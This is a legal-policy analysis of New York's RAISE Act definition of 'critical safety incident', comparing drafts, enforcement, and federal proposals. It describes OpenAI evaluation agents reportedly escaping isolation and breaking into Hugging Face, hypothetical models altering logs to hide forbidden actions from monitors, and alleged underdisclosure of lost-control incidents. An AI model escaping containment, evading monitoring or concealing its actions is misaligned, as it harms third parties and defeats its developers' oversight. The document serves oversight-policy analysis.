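Unless Congress or a court intervenes, New York's final text takes effect on January 1, 2027. From then on, every developer of a frontier model must tell the state about each "critical safety incident". The definition, in New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026), covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
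2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to two conditions.

Only the clause on deception can apply to an event that hurts nobody.

### Incidents that require harm

Under the clauses on weights and loss of control, injury to one person is enough to require a report, whether or not the event makes a disaster more likely. In this respect the final text is broader than the June 2025 text. Suppose a frontier model running warehouse robots ignores an order to stop and breaks a worker's arm. If that counts as loss of control, a term the statute does not define, the developer must report it. Under the June 2025 text, the developer would have had to report the accident only if it was evidence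 of an increased risk of critical harm.

But neither clause covers property damage. If a model escapes its developer's control and destroys $900 million worth of data without injuring anyone, the loss-of-control clause does not apply, and the damage is below the threshold for catastrophic risk.

That threshold leaves another gap. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's expert-level advice to release a pathogen that kills 20 people. A risk normally "materializes" when the feared event happens, which here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Nobody stole the weights, the developer did not lose control of the model, and the model did not deceive anyone, so the developer would apparently not have to report the attack. The June 2025 text would probably have covered it as an unauthorized use or a failure of controls that showed an increased risk. The new office could argue that a release that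 might have killed thousands is a catastrophic risk materializing even if it kills 20, but the wording doesn't easily support that reading.

The injury condition matters most for stolen weights. The thief may not use the model for months, and may then use it in another country, so the developer may never connect an injury with the theft. The duty to report begins only when the developer has reason to believe that both the theft and the injury have happened. A report at that point can help investigators but cannot warn anyone about the first attack. The best argument for the condition is that the state cannot retrieve the copies, but an earlier report would at least let officials help other developers look for the same intruder.

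### When a model deceives its developer

The deception clause applies when a model uses deception against the developer's own controls or monitoring. For example, it would apply if a model assigned to improve the developer's internal software opened files it was forbidden to open, then altered the log to hide this from the monitoring system. The clause does not cover an agent that fools a bank's security checks while working for the bank, even if the same trick would have worked on the developer.

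One condition is that the deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers deliberately build tests that try to elicit deception, to find the tendency before it causes trouble. If they had to report every positive result, the most diligent testers would file the most reports and would have a reason to test less. But under this condition, the state may not hear about a dangerous tendency until it appears in real work.

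The other condition is that the deception occurs "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that hides a skipped software test from its monitor has deceived its developer, but it has hardly made mass casualties more likely. The word "materially" excludes the tiny increases in risk that the June 2025 text might have covered. Like that text, the new wording doesn't specify the baseline for measuring the increase.

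### Four cases under both definitions

The table applies both definitions to three hypothetical cases and one real one, assuming that each text was in force and covered the developer.

| Case | June 2025 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, with no known injury | Report if the model is capable enough for the theft to increase the risk of critical harm | No report unless an injury results |
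| The system that monitors a company's internal agents fails for a day, with no consequence | Probably no report, unless the failure reveals a serious weakness | No report |
| A model doing internal work hides forbidden actions from its developer | Report if this is evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Report if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI agents under evaluation break into Hugging Face | Report | Arguable |

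Both definitions leave out most trivial faults, and they differ most over theft.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk cyber activity, and was supposed to keep the agents isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

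About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. There is no sign that anyone was injured.

The June 2025 text would have covered this incident fairly easily. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, OpenAI's controls had failed, and a coordinated attack on another company is good evidence of a greater risk of something worse. Under the final text, the clauses on weights and loss of control don't apply because nobody was injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic. Only the deception clause, which has an exception for evaluations, could still apply.

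OpenAI could argue that the exception applies. It had removed safeguards so that its evaluation would show how well the agents could defeat security controls, and the agents then defeated some controls that OpenAI had not meant to include. On this reading, the break-in was unwelcome but still happened in "the context of" an evaluation designed to elicit that kind of behavior.

The state could reply that "this behavior" means deceiving the developer in order to subvert the developer's controls. OpenAI had designed a test of hacking and was relying on its isolation measures to contain the test. The state's reading seems better, because the exception depends on what the evaluation was designed to elicit, not just on whether one was under way. OpenAI's reading would also exempt many of the escapes most worth reporting, since developers have good reason to remove safeguards when they test dangerous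 abilities.

The state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, which may be harder. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If nobody was watching closely, the agents may not have needed to deceive anyone. The clause may therefore not cover a model's escape from a careless developer, even though it would cover an escape that required deceiving a more watchful one.

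California's SB 53 was already in force in July. But when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, the complaint's caption cited the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under it. California can also argue that OpenAI misled the public or created a nuisance, and neither argument requires deciding whether the break-in was a critical safety incident.

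The suit also bears on whether companies will disclose harmless incidents voluntarily. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some other limited material. These are one side's claims. New York's loss-of-control clause would not have required OpenAI to report any of the lost-control incidents unless someone was injured.

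### Urgent notices and quarterly summaries

Besides the 72-hour report, New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours if an incident puts anyone in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. This duty arises only if the event already meets the definition of a critical safety incident, so it gives less early warning than the June 2025 text was meant to provide. If a thief copied a model's weights and announced an attack for the next day, this clause would not require the developer to call the police, because nobody would have been hurt yet, though presumably any sensible company would call them anyway.

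Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so outsiders have little chance of spotting a problem. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer and the office agree on another reasonable schedule. California imposes a similar duty, but developers can set a different schedule without the state's agreement, according to the provision quoted on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

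These summaries could cover some of what the incident definition leaves out. A company whose agents keep escaping during internal work should include the escapes in its assessment, and its published safety framework must explain how it manages the risk of models circumventing oversight. But the statute requires a summary of the assessment, not a list of incidents, so a company could describe the risk in general terms without mentioning a particular escape. The summaries are also poorly suited to reporting stolen weights, because the risk from a thief's copy doesn't come from the developer's internal use.

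### Who can see the reports

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, including employees who think their company is hiding one. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. The attorney general also publicized a whistleblower portal for tech workers in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

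Incident reports are exempt from New York's public-records law. The statute seems meant to exempt the internal-use summaries too, but it refers to them as reports under section 1421, and the duty to send them is in section 1422. A journalist who wanted a summary could argue that the exemption does not cover it. A court might well treat the reference as a drafting mistake, and the office must in any case limit access to these documents. Still, lawmakers could easily correct the number.

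The office can share reports with other government bodies, and the shared copies are also exempt. Narayan suggests that New York could share them with other states without new legislation, through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help with an incident that concerns the whole country, but not with one that developers didn't have to report.

From January 1, 2028, the office must also produce an annual report for the governor and legislative leaders, with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents and any recommended changes to the law. If only a few incidents meet the definition, the office may struggle to report anything useful about them without revealing which companies were involved. A year with no reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that little went wrong or that the problems that did occur fell outside the definition.

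### Who enforces the law

The new office in the Department of Financial Services is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. As deputy director, he will oversee the law's rollout. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large frontier developers must register by January 1.

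Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on November 17. It will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help other investigators in the attorney general's office and develop policy proposals. *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026) lists data privacy, digital scams and online safety among the unit's subjects, so frontier models will be only part of its work.

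The Act's civil penalties do not apply to a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident. New York's general law against repeated illegal acts in business might let the attorney general seek a court order against such a company, but a single missed report might not count as repeated. Private individuals cannot sue under the Act.

A large developer can also face a penalty for breaking its own published safety framework. If a framework promised to tell DIGIT about any theft of weights, the company would have to do so even though the incident definition does not require such a report. Careful companies can therefore commit themselves to more than the statute requires, but the risk of a penalty also gives them a reason to promise less.

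### Whether DIGIT could require more reports

DIGIT may be able to require some of the missing reports by rule. Section 1429, as reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), authorizes it to adopt rules to implement the Act and to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that SB 53 gives the California agency that oversees it no comparably broad power.

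If DIGIT required developers to report every theft of a frontier model's weights, its lawyers could argue that this is plainly an additional reporting requirement and that such reports promote safety. A developer could reply that the examples in section 1429 are much more modest. Those examples are information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and copies of safety frameworks. The developer could add that lawmakers had passed a definition covering thefts that caused no harm and then repealed it.

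New York's highest court accepted this kind of argument in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), when it struck down smoking restrictions that a health council had adopted after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree on its own. DIGIT would have a better case than the council did, because the RAISE Act expressly mentions additional reporting. A separate "weight security notice" would probably be easier to defend than a new definition of a critical safety incident, since an agency cannot rewrite a definition in a statute.

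Even under a valid rule, a notice about a harmless theft might have to rely on the general public-records exceptions for trade secrets and security, because the act's own exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents. Developers would have reason to object, since the notice could describe a weakness they had not yet fixed. Politics is also an obstacle, because DIGIT is part of the administration of Governor Hochul, who negotiated the narrower definition. But her position may be changing, as she said at the September announcement that the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch".

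### Proposals to widen reporting

New York legislators have started proposing additions before the law takes effect. Clark (2026) reported in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act* on September 21 that this new bill would build significantly on the state's AI safeguards.

At the end of October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced another bill, the RAISE Act 2.0 (S10731). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) says it would make developers report, within 72 hours, significant increases in a model's risk. In one way this would go further than the June 2025 text, which required reports only of events on its list. Developers might have to report a test showing that a model had become much better at designing weapons, even if the model had done nothing wrong. The bill would cover only companies that had spent more than $1 billion developing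 frontier models over three years, whether or not they had revenue.

Covered companies would also have to report each quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, and state-licensed examiners would check their safety practices. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which supports the bill, told StateScoop that outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face incident had limited access and only a few days for their review. A wider definition would still leave developers to decide what to put in their reports, a problem that examiners would help with. Neither bill is close to becoming law. New York's two-year legislative term ends in December, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce either one if it has not passed by then.

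In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, shortly after the Hugging Face break-in. The bill also uses the term "critical safety incident", but three of its four triggers require no harm. Developers would have 72 hours to report unauthorized access to model weights, loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception. They would have to report the theft in the table even if the thief never ran the model. They would also have to report the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control, whether or not the agents had deceived anyone.

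The bill had not passed by late November. Senate negotiators have been working on a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

If Congress passed a reporting law and left New York's in place, section 1422 would let DIGIT accept the federal standard as a substitute. The federal standard, which could be a guidance document, would have to be at least roughly as strict as New York's and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer would declare to DIGIT that it intended to follow the federal standard, and from then on failing to meet that standard would also violate New York law.

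The developer would also have to send DIGIT copies of its federal incident reports when it filed them. Under a standard like the FRONTIER Act's, New York would receive reports of harmless thefts that its own definition leaves out. But a developer that wanted to tell New York less could choose to keep filing separate reports under the state's narrower definition.
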